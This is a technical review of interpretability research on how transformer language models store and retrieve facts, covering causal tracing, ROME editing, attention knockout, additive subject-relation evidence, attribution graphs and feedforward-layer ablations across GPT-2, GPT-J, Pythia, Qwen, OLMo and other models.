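In tests of 7,500 false facts on GPT-2 XL, such as the claim that Pierre Curie worked in medicine, editing made the new answer more probable than the old one in 100% of cases and 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects whose answers should not have changed, the true answer was more probable than the false one 75.4% of the time after the edit, compared with 78.1% before. Edits generalised best at the subject's last token around layer 18, close to where tracing had found the strongest effects. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation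 that the facts are stored there.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing predicts the best layer to edit for individual facts, rather than on average. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly and edited each one at nine different layers. If tracing finds the layer where a fact is stored, editing that layer should work better than editing another. At layer 6, the default for ROME in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. At most other layers it was near zero. Layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

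ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last. This left little variation for tracing to explain, and the layer's large share may mostly reflect failures at the last layer. But Hase and colleagues got much the same result with other measures of success, GPT-2 XL, three other editing methods, and other editing goals, such as erasing a fact instead of replacing it. Tracing explained at most 3.2 additional percentage points of the variation in any of these tests. It helped most when the edit had to make the model give the true answer to a noisy prompt, the task closest to tracing itself.

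They conclude that tracing finds where the representations carry information about a fact, while editing finds where an intervention can override it. A feedforward layer can overwrite what five or ten other layers have accumulated, so successful editing at layer 6 does not show that the fact was stored there. The results are still consistent with the finding that the subject's last token matters, since ROME works better there than at other tokens.

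ROME's edits also change less than a whole fact. Meng and colleagues note that editing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" does not change the reversed statement. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* found that edited models often failed when tested on such reversals or on synonyms of the new answer. Both results suggest that ROME changes an association between particular tokens.

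### Blocking attention to the subject and the relation

Causal tracing shows where restored information is enough to bring back an answer, but not when that information moves. To find out, Geva and colleagues (2023) introduced attention knockout. They set the scores between the last position's query and the keys of chosen tokens to −∞, which softmax turns into weights of exactly zero. The last position then receives nothing directly from those tokens, and the remaining weights still sum to one.

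The experiments used about 1,200 prompts per model that the model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" with the answer "Apple". They blocked attention in a sliding window of nine neighbouring layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J.

Blocking the last position's attention to the subject's tokens in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other tokens, which express the relation, lowered the probability by 35% to 45%, at earlier layers. The last position therefore receives the relation before the subject. This order also held when the relation came first in the prompt, although blocking the relation then lowered the probability more and over a wider range of layers.

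Some of the damage is unrelated to factual recall, because blocking attention to the first token of a prompt harms these models' predictions whatever that token is. When Geva and colleagues left attention to the first token unblocked, the largest drop from blocking the subject shrank from 60% to 40%. In layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J, the drop from blocking the relation shrank from about 20% to under 5%. The two peaks remained in the same order, so their order is more reliable than the exact percentages.

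When the last position in GPT-2 XL was allowed to attend to only one of the subject's tokens, the answer usually kept most of its probability if that was the subject's last token, and typically lost 50% to 100% of it otherwise. Information moves only forwards, so only the last token of a name can draw on the whole name.

### How attributes collect at the subject

Geva and colleagues read the stream at the subject's last token through the logit lens and found words related to the subject. At layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, "Iron Man" gave "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". To measure this, they collected Wikipedia paragraphs that mention each subject and removed common words and short fragments. This left about 1,150 candidate tokens per subject in GPT-2 XL. Then

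attributes rate = share of the lens's top 50 tokens that are among the subject's candidates

At the subject's last token, the rate rose through the layers to nearly 50%, much higher than at the first subject token, the token after the subject, or the last position. The candidates make up about 2% of the vocabulary, so a random list of 50 tokens would have a rate of about 2%.

Little of this comes from the embeddings. In GPT-2 XL, the best single token of a name scored 19.3% on average, and the average of the name's embeddings scored 4.1%. To find the source of the rest, the researchers set either the feedforward or the attention outputs at the subject's last token to zero in ten consecutive layers and measured the rate at layer 40. Zeroing early feedforward layers lowered the rate by about 88%, while zeroing attention lowered it by less than 30%.

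That gap probably overstates the role of feedforward layers in storing facts, because setting ten outputs to zero can do damage that has little to do with facts, and the first layer seems to do a lot of general preparation. But the contents of the layers support the main conclusion. Geva and colleagues examined the value vectors that contributed most in the first 20 layers of GPT-2 XL. For the composer Leonard Bernstein, a vector in layer 4 favoured "violin", "opera" and "composer". For Beats Music, one in layer 20 favoured "Apple" and "iPod". They chose these examples by hand and did not count how common such cases are.

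The rate counts a token as an attribute if it occurs in a paragraph about the subject, whether or not it is true of the subject, so much of what it counts is an attribute only in a loose sense. For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, the top words at layer 40 included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". Enrichment as measured here adds many associated words to the stream, and another mechanism must select the one that the prompt asks for.

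### How one attribute reaches the last position

Information from the relation reaches the last position before information from the subject, so Geva and colleagues suspected that the last position works as a query that extracts the matching attribute. They applied the unembedding to each layer's attention output at that position and checked whether the top word was the model's final answer. They call a match an extraction event. They repeated this check for feedforward outputs. The table gives the share of prompts with at least one extraction event in any layer.

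| Output read at the last position | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, nothing blocked | 68.2% | 76.7% |
| Attention, only the subject's last token and the last position visible | 44.4% | 34.8% |
| Attention, subject's tokens blocked | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| Attention, only the subject's tokens visible | 31.5% | 45.6% |
| Feedforward, nothing blocked | 31.3% | 41.0% |

In GPT-2 XL, extraction happened mostly in the upper layers, where blocking attention to the subject had impaired prediction the most. Attention was the main route for extraction, but not the only one. The figure for feedforward layers includes cases in which they repeated what attention had already found. Geva and colleagues report that the feedforward event came after an attention event in 17.4% of examples, and that there was no attention event in another 10.2%.

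The measure counts only outputs that name the answer by themselves, so it can miss a constant "capital of" update. This is one reason the account is hard to compare directly with the o vector account.

When the subject was blocked, attention still extracted the answer for 30.2% of prompts in GPT-2 XL. Some subject information may have reached the last position through the tokens after the subject. In other prompts, the relation may have been enough for a good guess, since few languages are likely answers to a question about someone's mother tongue.

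Attention heads must often select the attribute from a long list of candidates at the subject, rather than copy the top word. Geva and colleagues checked the attribute's rank in the subject's stream at each extraction event and found an average of 999.5 out of about 50,000 tokens. A few very poor ranks could account for much of that average, so the typical rank may be much better than 1,000th.

Extraction also depends on enrichment. When the researchers replaced the enriched subject vectors fed to the attention sublayers with versions from early layers, the extraction rate fell by up to 50%. Doing the same to the other tokens' vectors lowered the rate less. Most of the benefit from processing those tokens came from the first layer, which raised the extraction rate from 0.05 with plain embeddings to 0.59.

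Some of the heads hold facts of their own. A head's value and output matrices multiply into one matrix W, and with e as a token's embedding,

G(t, w) = e(t) · W · e(w)

estimates how much the head raises word w when it attends to token t. For 30.2% of the extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, some head had the answer among the ten highest-scoring words for one of the subject's tokens. One head in layer 36 of GPT-2 XL pairs "Korean" with "Seoul" and "Norwegian" with "Oslo". These pairings were spread over 150 of the model's 1,200 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45, and seven heads extracted the answer for at least 10% of the prompts.

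G is an approximation because real heads read enriched vectors rather than plain embeddings, but it agrees with the head in GPT-2 small that produced capitals from the embeddings of country names. Other pairings look more like guesses than facts. For example, a head in layer 31 connects "Sven" with "Swedish" and "Tsuk" with "Japanese", which would often give the right nationality for a person about whom the model has no other information.

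Geva and colleagues name two limits of their method. First, the lens is weak in early layers, though they doubt that this explains the rising attributes rate, because the rate is low at the embeddings and still rises in the last layers, where the lens works better. Second, blocking attention at one layer does not remove information that moved at an earlier layer, so they blocked several layers at once. The prompts are also short factual statements that the model already completed correctly, so we can learn little from the results about how recall fails.

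### Newer and different models

Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, ran versions of these tests on models from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families, and on smaller models that DeepSeek trained from Qwen and Llama to imitate its R1 model. They used 100 facts and focused on the subject's last token, so their results concern enrichment, not extraction.

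Choe and colleagues added noise and then restored the outputs of different layers. In GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B, restoring early feedforward layers recovered the most probability, as in earlier work. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B and the DeepSeek model based on it, restoring early attention layers also recovered a lot, mainly around the fourth layer. They then restored the residual stream but kept either the feedforward or the attention outputs noisy. In the Qwen model, keeping the outputs of the most important feedforward layers noisy removed 84% of the recovered probability, compared with only 8% for the most important attention layers.

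These two results conflict. Choe and colleagues argue that the second test underestimates the role of attention because information can bypass a blocked layer. They therefore ran a third test, setting attention or feedforward outputs to zero in five layers at a time. They then counted how many of the subject's top words were still relevant, including words close in meaning to the candidates. Removing early attention greatly reduced this number in the Qwen models, while removing early feedforward layers did so in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B.

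They conclude that Qwen models store facts more in attention than in feedforward layers. Their data support a weaker claim, that early attention matters more in Qwen than in GPT-2 and that feedforward layers still matter in both. Both parts contribute in their results for the larger Qwen models, and the result of the second test could mean that attention contributes but is replaceable.

Models in the same family don't always behave alike either. Llama 3.2 3B lost the most when early attention was missing, unlike the 1B and 8B models, and early attention also helped in GPT-2 Large. The DeepSeek models mostly behaved like the models they were built from, but the 7B version based on Qwen gave inconsistent results. Choe and colleagues could not explain the pattern by the length of subject names, the size of the feedforward layers, the number and type of attention heads, or the vocabulary.

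In models from 2024 and 2025, enrichment also appears to happen in several separate layers. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, studied Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B with prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They first froze the subject's vectors at some layer and reused them in all later ones, to find the earliest layer where they could do this and the model would still answer "German". Then they sent the subject through only a few of the layers up to that point. In the skipped layers they inserted vectors from a prompt about Bill Gates, so that any information leaking from those layers would favour "English".

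For most facts, the subject's vectors were ready by the early-to-middle layers, as in the older models. But one layer was not enough, and the necessary layers were often not next to each other. For most facts, at least one alternative set of layers, usually deeper and longer, also worked. Hochman and colleagues suggest that this could explain the results of Hase and colleagues, because an edit may succeed at any step the subject's representation has to pass through, even if the fact is stored elsewhere. Hochman and colleagues' method treats each layer as a unit, so it does not separate attention from feedforward layers.

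Mixture-of-experts models send each token to a few of many small feedforward networks, called experts, which can be tested individually. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) restored the outputs of individual experts. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, one expert in layer 44 repeatedly helped restore factual answers more than other active experts in that layer did, although it accounted for only part of the recovery. In Mixtral, only the whole set of selected experts stood out.

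Information about the subject also flows to the last position in Mamba models, which have no attention heads and instead carry a compressed state from one token to the next. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) adapted attention knockout to these models and found that blocking information flow from the subject to the last position in the later middle layers clearly lowered the answer's probability in Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and GPT-2.

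*Too Late to Recall* (2025) found the same early and late sites as Meng and colleagues in all the language models it tested. When the subject came as a picture, three LLaVA models, which add image input to such a language model, did not use the early feedforward layers, but Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B did. A model can therefore have the mechanism for enriching a subject and not use it for some inputs.

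The largest departures from Geva and colleagues' account concern extraction. In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) tested the multilingual models XGLM, EuroLLM and mT5. Subject information reached the last position in the later layers, as in GPT-2 XL, but information from the other tokens did not arrive strictly before it. In EuroLLM and mT5, information from those tokens mattered in both the early and later layers. Causal tracing found early feedforward effects at the subject in EuroLLM and mT5 but none in XGLM, even on English prompts.

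Fierro and colleagues also repeated the test for extraction events and found that feedforward layers in XGLM and EuroLLM often produced the answer. In most languages, this happened even when no earlier attention output had produced it, so the feedforward layers were not only repeating what attention had extracted. On English prompts, attention dominated extraction in both models, as it had in GPT-2 XL.

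## How subject evidence and relation evidence add up at the last position

An attention head can help a model answer "Italy" even if "Italy" doesn't rank first in the head's own output. The count of extraction events in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J leaves out this kind of help. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) looked for it in *Summing Up The Facts* by measuring how much each component raises the score of the right answer. They concluded that Pythia-2.8B recalls facts mainly by adding up partial evidence at the last position, some of it about the subject and some about the relation.

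They call a computation additive if it meets three conditions:

- Several components raise the score of the right answer directly and independently of each other.
- The components differ in kind, meaning that they favour different sets of words.
- Their contributions reinforce each other on the right answer, even if it isn't the top word of any single component.

The score is the word's logit minus the average logit of all words, so raising every logit equally does not change the score. Under the condition about kind, adding the same contribution repeatedly, such as six copies of one capitals vector, does not count as additive recall.

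For the prompt "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", some components raise the scores of words about the Colosseum, such as "Italy" and "Rome", and others raise the scores of countries, such as "Italy" and "Spain". Suppose each group adds 3 to the scores of its words. "Italy" then gains 6, while "Rome" and "Spain" gain 3 each. If all three started with equal scores, "Italy" ends up about 20 times (e³) as probable as either of the others. Pythia ranks "Italy" first for this prompt, followed by another country ("Albania") and then another word about the Colosseum ("Rome").

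Chughtai and colleagues also give the example of testing whether a number is divisible by 6. A model could memorise the multiples of 6, or it could add 1 to the score for "yes" if the number is even, add another 1 if it is a multiple of 3, and give "no" a fixed score of 1.5. "Yes" then wins only for multiples of 6, where it scores 2. The researchers speculate that training favours the additive solution because several simple circuits need fewer consecutive steps than one precise circuit. The softmax function also reduces the effect of small errors, because it widens the gap between the word that gets all the evidence and the words that get half of it.

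### Splitting a head's output by source token

A head's output at the last position is a weighted sum over the tokens it attends to. Let aⱼ be the attention weight on token j, xⱼ the normalised stream there, and W the product of the head's value and output matrices. Leaving aside the final normalisation, which rescales everything, token j's contribution to the score of a word w through this head is

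aⱼ × (u_w · W xⱼ)

where u_w is the word's unembedding row. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same decomposition to study how a model represents relations.

For each head, Chughtai and colleagues added up these contributions to the right answer over the subject's tokens ("The Colosseum") and, separately, over the relation's tokens ("is in the country of"). They averaged both totals over all prompts with the same relation and took the ratio. They call a head a subject head for that relation if the subject's tokens contribute more than ten times as much as the relation's, and a relation head if the reverse is true. The other important heads are mixed heads. The researchers admit that the boundaries are somewhat arbitrary, especially for mixed heads.

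The split shows where the head read the information, which may not be where the information came from. By the time a head attends to "country", earlier heads may have written information about the Colosseum at that position. The researchers think the method is mostly reasonable for their short prompts but could mislead in longer texts.

Their dataset is small, with 106 handwritten prompts covering ten relations. The capitals relation, for example, covers ten countries. They kept only prompts where the model ranked the right answer among its top ten words, usually first. They also used GPT-4 to draft lists of other words related to each subject and relation, then filtered the lists by hand. Most of the answers are common words, such as the names of sports and countries, which makes the heads easier to interpret.

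### Subject heads and their misfires

Head 17 of layer 22 raises the score of "basketball" when the prompt is about Michael Jordan. It attends strongly to his name whatever the question, but less to the names of athletes in other sports. Subject heads like this one therefore still raise the score of "basketball" in the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", which Chughtai and colleagues call a misfire. The model can still answer correctly because other components raise the scores of countries and not sports.

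To see what a head would extract from a subject, they applied its matrix W to the enriched vector at the subject's last token and read the result as words. Head 2 of layer 17 gave "USA" for Michael Jordan, "Italy" and "Rome" for the Colosseum, and "England" for Stephen Hawking. Head 9 of layer 21 gave "basketball" for Jordan, "soccer" for David Beckham, "tennis" for Roger Federer, and "fight" for the Colosseum.

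This changes Geva and colleagues' account of attribute extraction, in which the relation shapes the query at the last position and so selects the matching attribute. If subject heads extract "basketball" regardless of the relation, much of the selection has to happen when the contributions add up. Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful of cases, all concerning countries, in which a head's attention depends on the relation in an understandable way. For example, head 2 of layer 17 attends more to the subject when the prompt asks for a country or city.

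### Relation heads and mixed heads

Relation heads raise the scores of many possible answers to the question and depend little on the subject. For "England has the capital city of", the top words of the strongest relation head are "city" and "cities", while "London" is 8th, "Paris" 25th and "Delhi" 31st. To test this, the researchers swapped the outputs of the top five relation heads between prompts about different subjects. For sports, performance did not drop on average, and for countries, the right answer's lead over the other prompt's answer shrank slightly.

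Subject and relation evidence are less separate in a larger model. In Pythia-6.9B, head 6 of layer 26 attends only to the relation's tokens, yet it raises "basketball" for Jordan and "soccer" for Beckham. The researchers suspected that an earlier head had already copied facts about the player to the word "sport". When they blocked attention from the relation's tokens to the subject's, the head raised the same set of sports for every player. They expect larger models to use more sophisticated circuits than those they describe.

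Mixed heads read from both the subject's tokens and the relation's tokens. For the Colosseum prompt, head 22 of layer 23 adds 0.96 to the score of "Italy" from the subject's tokens and 0.30 from the relation's. For "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", head 15 of layer 22 adds 0.40 to the score of "basketball" from his name and 1.03 from the relation's tokens, which raise only "games" by more.

The relation's part of a mixed head often favours the right answer too, and the researchers attribute this to subject information that has leaked into the relation's tokens. When they blocked the leak in 18 combinations of head and prompt, the right answer fell by an average of 167 places in the relation's part. Nearly all of that average comes from one combination, in which the answer was already below 22,000th place and fell another 2,860. The average fall in the other 17 is about 9 places. The leak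 is clear in some cases, such as the Colosseum prompt, where "Italy" fell from 1st to 16th place in one head and from 1st to 78th in another.

Both kinds of evidence may also arrive at similar depths. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) blocked attention from the last position to either the subject's tokens or the relation's tokens in a multilingual model. Recall dropped sharply when either was blocked in layers 10 to 20, for both English and non-English prompts.

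### Feedforward layers raise the whole class

Chughtai and colleagues added up the outputs of all feedforward layers at the last position and converted the sum into word scores. For a range of relations, the sum raised the scores of many members of the attribute class, such as sports or countries, including the right answer, but did not favour the right answer over the others. Some members gained more than others, but the pattern stayed nearly the same when the subject changed.

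The top words for "England has the capital city of" are "Budapest", "Oslo", "Birmingham", "Belfast" and "Cincinnati". "Warsaw" ranks 32nd, and "London" is not in the top 50. For the Eiffel Tower's country, the list includes "Niger", "Georgia", "Haiti" and "Kenya", but "France" is not in the top 50.

In the researchers' chart, the right answer gains less than other members of its class, which may partly reflect how they chose the comparison. Their charts for heads compare the right answer with the average of the five other members that changed most, and a typical member would gain less than that average even if the layers had no preference. The absence of "London" and "France" from the top words is better evidence that the layers don't favour the right answer.

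The push barely changes with the subject, as the claim that the o vector is a constant update predicts. Merullo and colleagues had not measured this. But the measurement covers only the scores of selected words, summed over all layers, so the underlying vectors could still differ in other directions. The list for England also looks more like "city" than "capital of", since it includes Birmingham, Cincinnati and Omaha, which are not national capitals. If the feedforward layers raise the scores of cities in general, the subject evidence has to distinguish London from Manchester as well as from Paris.

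The layers may also not ignore the subject entirely in the English example. About a dozen of the top 50 words, including "Manchester", "Leeds" and "Derby", are names of English towns, which could reflect some influence from "England". Many are also names of American towns, so the layers may simply favour such names for every country, but the published list alone isn't enough to tell.

For each of the four kinds of component, the table gives its share of the right answer's final score over the whole dataset, leaving out several components that lower that score. The other columns show how much the loss (the negative log probability of the right answer) rose when the researchers removed a component's direct path to the output. They left the indirect paths intact because later layers often compensate for a deleted component.

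| Component | Share of the score | Loss increase, capitals | Loss increase, countries of landmarks | Loss increase, sports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 18% | 67% | 250% | 17% |
| Relation heads | 24% | 206% | 710% | 254% |
| Mixed heads | 27% | 91% | 375% | 346% |
| Feedforward layers | 30% | 223% | 207% | 483% |

For capitals, the loss starts at 1.41, which means the right answer typically gets a probability of about 24%. Removing the feedforward layers' direct contribution lowers that probability to about 1%. All four kinds therefore matter, but the shares measure how far the answer rises above the average word, not above competing answers.

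This describes only the feedforward layers' direct effect on the word scores. Their indirect effect, through later layers, may still depend on the subject. Chughtai and colleagues swapped all feedforward outputs at the last position between prompts about different athletes and saw no clear effect on average. For some other relations, the indirect effect did depend on the subject, and they did not explain why.

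*Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) gives another reason to think that feedforward layers use information about the subject. It studies questions with several right answers, which the model lists one after another. When the researchers disturbed the subject's tokens, the most important attention outputs were in the middle layers at the last position. The most important feedforward outputs were in the early layers at the subject and in the late layers at the last position. The researchers suggest that the late feedforward layers promote answers using the subject information that attention has delivered.

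### The same sum in features

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found a similar pattern using transcoder features instead of whole heads and layers. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced a model's feedforward layers with a cross-layer transcoder. For each prompt, they added error terms to make up the difference from the original model, and they froze the attention weights and the normalisation factors. The direct effect of one feature on another, or on a word's score, is then

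effect = activity of the source feature × weight of the connection

and the input to each feature is the sum of these effects. A diagram of the strongest effects is called an attribution graph. The researchers label the features and group similar ones by hand.

"Circuit Tracing" studied an 18-layer model that completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" at 65% probability. The words "plays" and "sport" activate "say a sport" features, which raise "basketball", "football" and other sports. The name activates features related to basketball, which raise "basketball" and lower "football". Suppressing either the "sport" group or the "Michael Jordan" group greatly reduced the score of "basketball" but affected the other group much less, as one would expect if the two paths are largely independent.

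Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that subject and relation evidence add up in a similar way for capitals in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, "Texas" features and "say a capital" features both raise the logit for "Austin" in the last step.

The researchers then suppressed groups of features in the original model by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal activity. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left the "say a capital" features largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" features made the model give answers that weren't capitals. When they suppressed "Texas" and activated the "California" features from a prompt about Oakland, the answer changed to "Sacramento".

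The "say a capital" features resemble a relation vector, because each feature writes fixed vectors into the stream and the Oakland graph has the same structure as the Dallas one. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features affect the answer through two paths. One adds evidence directly to the word scores, as in the additive account. The other passes through "say Austin" features, which sum their inputs, become active only above a threshold, and write output specific to Austin.

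The graphs describe the replacement model, so the changed answers of the original model are the strongest evidence. When the researchers intervene, they hold the features in earlier layers at set values, so the direct effects on intermediate features there have to match the graph. The error terms make the replacement model reproduce the original's output on one prompt, but it may compute that output differently. Without the error terms, the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model led to the same next word as the original on only 50% of test prompts.

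Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from the successes. The graphs also can't show why the heads attended to the tokens that carry "Texas" and "capital", because the method freezes the attention weights. Chughtai and colleagues examined attention directly, but only in much smaller models and on short prompts.

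## When feedforward layers supply the answer and when attention heads do

The one-shot prompt about Poland does not contain the word "Warsaw", so GPT2-Medium has to recall it. If an earlier sentence of the prompt named Poland's capital, the model could copy the word instead. Merullo and colleagues call a prompt abstractive if the model has to recall the answer from training, and extractive if the prompt contains the answer's exact tokens. They used pairs of such prompts to find out which tasks need the late feedforward layers.

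### Two pairs of prompts

For the capitals, the abstractive prompt gives the worked example about Somalia and then asks about Poland. The extractive prompt is the same, except that it starts with two sentences naming the capitals of both countries. With the extractive prompt, "Poland" is never the top word in the layer-by-layer readings of GPT2-Medium. The top word is "St" after layer 15 and "Warsaw" from layer 16 on, which is three layers earlier than "Warsaw" takes the lead with the abstractive prompt. In the averages over all the capitals, the ranks of the country and its capital no longer cross.

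The two versions of the coloured-objects task differ by a single character. In both, the worked example is about the colour of a silver keychain, and the question is about the colour of a brown sheet of paper. If the example's answer is "Silver", the model should answer "Brown", which isn't in the prompt. If it is "silver", the model should answer "brown", which is in the prompt. The first version hardly counts as factual recall, because the model must have learned in training that "Brown" is the capitalised form of "brown" but needs no fact about the world.

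Attention heads copy text from the prompt, because only they move information between positions. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* describes a 2023 study by Variengien and Winsor in which middle layers process the request and attention heads in later layers copy the answer from the prompt.

### Removing feedforward layers from the top

Merullo and colleagues removed the feedforward parts of GPT2-Medium's last five layers, then of the last ten, and so on, leaving attention in place. After each step they measured accuracy on the abstractive and extractive versions of the task. They repeated this with the other three sizes of GPT-2, with GPT-J and with BLOOM. In all six models, accuracy on the abstractive prompts collapsed long before accuracy on the extractive ones, for both colours and capitals.

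Removing 24 of BLOOM's 70 feedforward layers took out 39 billion of its 176 billion parameters. Accuracy on the coloured objects task then dropped by 17% on extractive prompts and by 73%, down to 1%, on abstractive prompts.

These figures are almost certainly percentage points. If the 73% were relative, BLOOM would have started below 4%, yet GPT2-Medium, about 500 times smaller, gets 41% on the same task. If it is in points, BLOOM started at about 74%. The paper also describes a rise from 4.5% to 29.5% as a gain of 25%. The 17% is probably in points too, although the text doesn't give the starting accuracy for extractive prompts.

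### General damage

Removing a third of a model's feedforward layers may make it worse at everything. The extractive prompts control for this, since they use the same model with the same layers removed and nearly the same text. BLOOM could still read the question and pick out the right colour, so the removal did not cause a general failure.

The control is imperfect because copying may be more robust than recall. In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) added steering vectors to three models to switch them between copying from the prompt and answering from memory. They could make the models copy by intervening at various places in the input, but restoring recall was more fragile and depended strongly on intervening at the answer's tokens in the prompt. If recall is generally fragile, almost any damage would hurt the abstractive prompts first. Merullo and colleagues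 did not remove a similar number of attention parts for comparison, and they note that the extractive version of the capitals task is much easier.

The order of removal also matters. *Folding Language Models into Themselves* (2026) cites earlier work in which deleting middle layers did little harm, while the first and last layers were the most sensitive. Its own experiments tested whether several layers can share one set of weights, and the errors were 20 to 200 times higher at the two ends of the network. Top-down removal starts at a sensitive end, so removing the same number of feedforward parts from the middle would be a useful comparison.

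It would also help to know what the damaged models answered. Answering "brown" instead of "Brown" counts as an error, just as nonsense does, but it would mean that BLOOM found the colour and lost only the capital letter. Nonsense would mean much broader damage. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026) removes spans of feedforward layers from models whose memory conflicts with the prompt, and counts the answers that match neither the memory nor the prompt. The same count would be informative for BLOOM.

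In GPT2-Medium, replacing the removed layers with the uppercasing vector recovered 25 of the 36.5 points lost on the abstractive colours. This is partial evidence that the removal did not mainly cause general damage. Merullo and colleagues report no such repair for the other models.

Even if general damage were small, the experiment could not show at which tokens the feedforward layers contribute to the answer, because it removes whole sublayers at every token, including those of the subject. It also could not show how they contribute. Removing a layer that adds the same "capital of" vector for every country would hurt recall, and so would removing a layer that stores each capital separately.

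### A narrower cut in a newer model

A more selective removal gives a similar result in OLMo-2 7B, a 2024 model whose training data are public. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, removed parts of the weight matrices in three feedforward layers (23 to 25) and left the layers themselves in place. For each matrix W they collected the vectors that enter it and the gradients of the loss at its output, over about 20 million tokens. The main directions of the inputs are vⱼ, with strengths μⱼ, and those of the gradients are uᵢ, with strengths λᵢ. The matrix can then be rewritten as

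W = sum over i and j of Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ

The product λᵢμⱼ estimates the curvature of the loss for each piece, meaning how sharply the loss rises on average when that piece changes. Pieces that many inputs rely on have high curvature, while those that matter for only a few have low curvature because their effects mostly vanish in the average. The researchers kept the pieces with the highest curvature until these made up 60% of the total curvature, and deleted the rest.

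| Task | Accuracy kept after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic-heavy mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

The gap between questions with and without the source text is in the same direction as the gap in BLOOM. General damage was modest. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 19.0 to 22.8. But the layers came from a search for the best way to suppress memorised passages, so other layers might give different results.

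The edit also hurt recall of some facts more than others. Accuracy on the most common relations, such as a country's largest city, changed by only a few points, while accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78% of its original value. So "answers from memory" is too broad a category. Common relations such as "capital of" may depend on weights that many inputs share, and losing those weights would also harm other tasks.

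### Two accounts of the same answer

These experiments suggest, as a rough rule, that attention is enough for copying but feedforward layers are needed for recall. They don't show which feedforward layers recall the fact, or at which token. In Merullo and colleagues' account, attention heads copy "Poland" to the last position, and a late feedforward layer there turns it into "Warsaw". In Geva and colleagues' 2023 account, early feedforward layers add Poland's attributes at the word "Poland", and attention heads later read out the capital.

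| | Late application (Merullo and colleagues) | Attribute extraction (Geva and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT2-Medium in most detail; three other GPT-2 sizes, GPT-J, BLOOM | GPT-2 XL, GPT-J |
| Prompts | Mostly questions after one worked example | Unfinished statements without an example |
| Data | Three main tasks, each with a single relation, such as 248 capitals | About 1,200 facts per model, covering many relations |
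| Where feedforward layers matter | Last position, late layers | Subject's last token, early layers |
| Sign that the answer has appeared | It ranks first in the running vector | It ranks first in the output of one sublayer |
| Main interventions | Removing or replacing late feedforward outputs | Blocking attention to the subject; zeroing outputs at the subject |

The worked example probably doesn't explain the difference between them, because Lv and colleagues saw the same switch in GPT-2 small with and without examples. Word order also made little difference. The constant part of layer 10's feedforward output was aligned with the direction from country to capital almost equally for "France's capital is" (0.944) and "the capital of France is" (0.946). The pattern also appeared with prompts asking who developed a product, but at layer 8 and with a weaker alignment of 0.635.

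The subjects may matter more. Most well-known countries have one-token names, while Geva and colleagues' facts include many people, companies and products whose names take several tokens. The lens would miss such a name even if attention heads had copied it, and the model has to join the tokens before it can look up a fact. These subjects seem to need enrichment, and the *Primer* describes an example from Nanda and colleagues' work on athletes. Early attention heads gather the parts of a name at its last token, and feedforward layers there turn the name into a representation of the athlete's sport, which later heads can easily extract.

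The relation could enter the stream before the subject but take effect after it, which would reconcile two findings that seem to conflict. When Geva and colleagues blocked attention, the relation mattered at earlier layers than the subject did. In Merullo and colleagues' readings, the country appears first and the relation is applied afterwards. Information about the relation can be in the stream without any related word ranking high, and a late feedforward layer needs that information to add a "capital of" vector rather than some other one.

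The two criteria also measure different things, so one prompt can meet both. In GPT-2 small, the head that outputs some capitals by itself comes close to an extraction event, although a later feedforward layer completes the switch. Lv and colleagues found that head 7 of layer 10 and head 10 of layer 11 also help to suppress the country's name. When they replaced these heads' outputs with averages, the country's probability fell less in layer 10 but still fell steeply in layer 11.

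### Subjects that attention copies too early

Merullo and colleagues write that it is "unclear how and when these mechanisms interact", but they conjecture that attention heads learn to copy the subject to the last position because the next word is usually about it. On this view, if the early layers have enriched the subject with its attributes, the heads copy those too. If enrichment isn't possible, the heads copy only the subject, and the model has to apply the relation afterwards. That would explain why the subject's name appears first.

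The conjecture leaves open what would make enrichment impossible. The model is very unlikely to be the cause, since Meng and colleagues found the early feedforward site at the subject in GPT2-Medium too. The conjecture fits uppercasing best, because a model wouldn't need to store "Brown" as an attribute of the colour brown.

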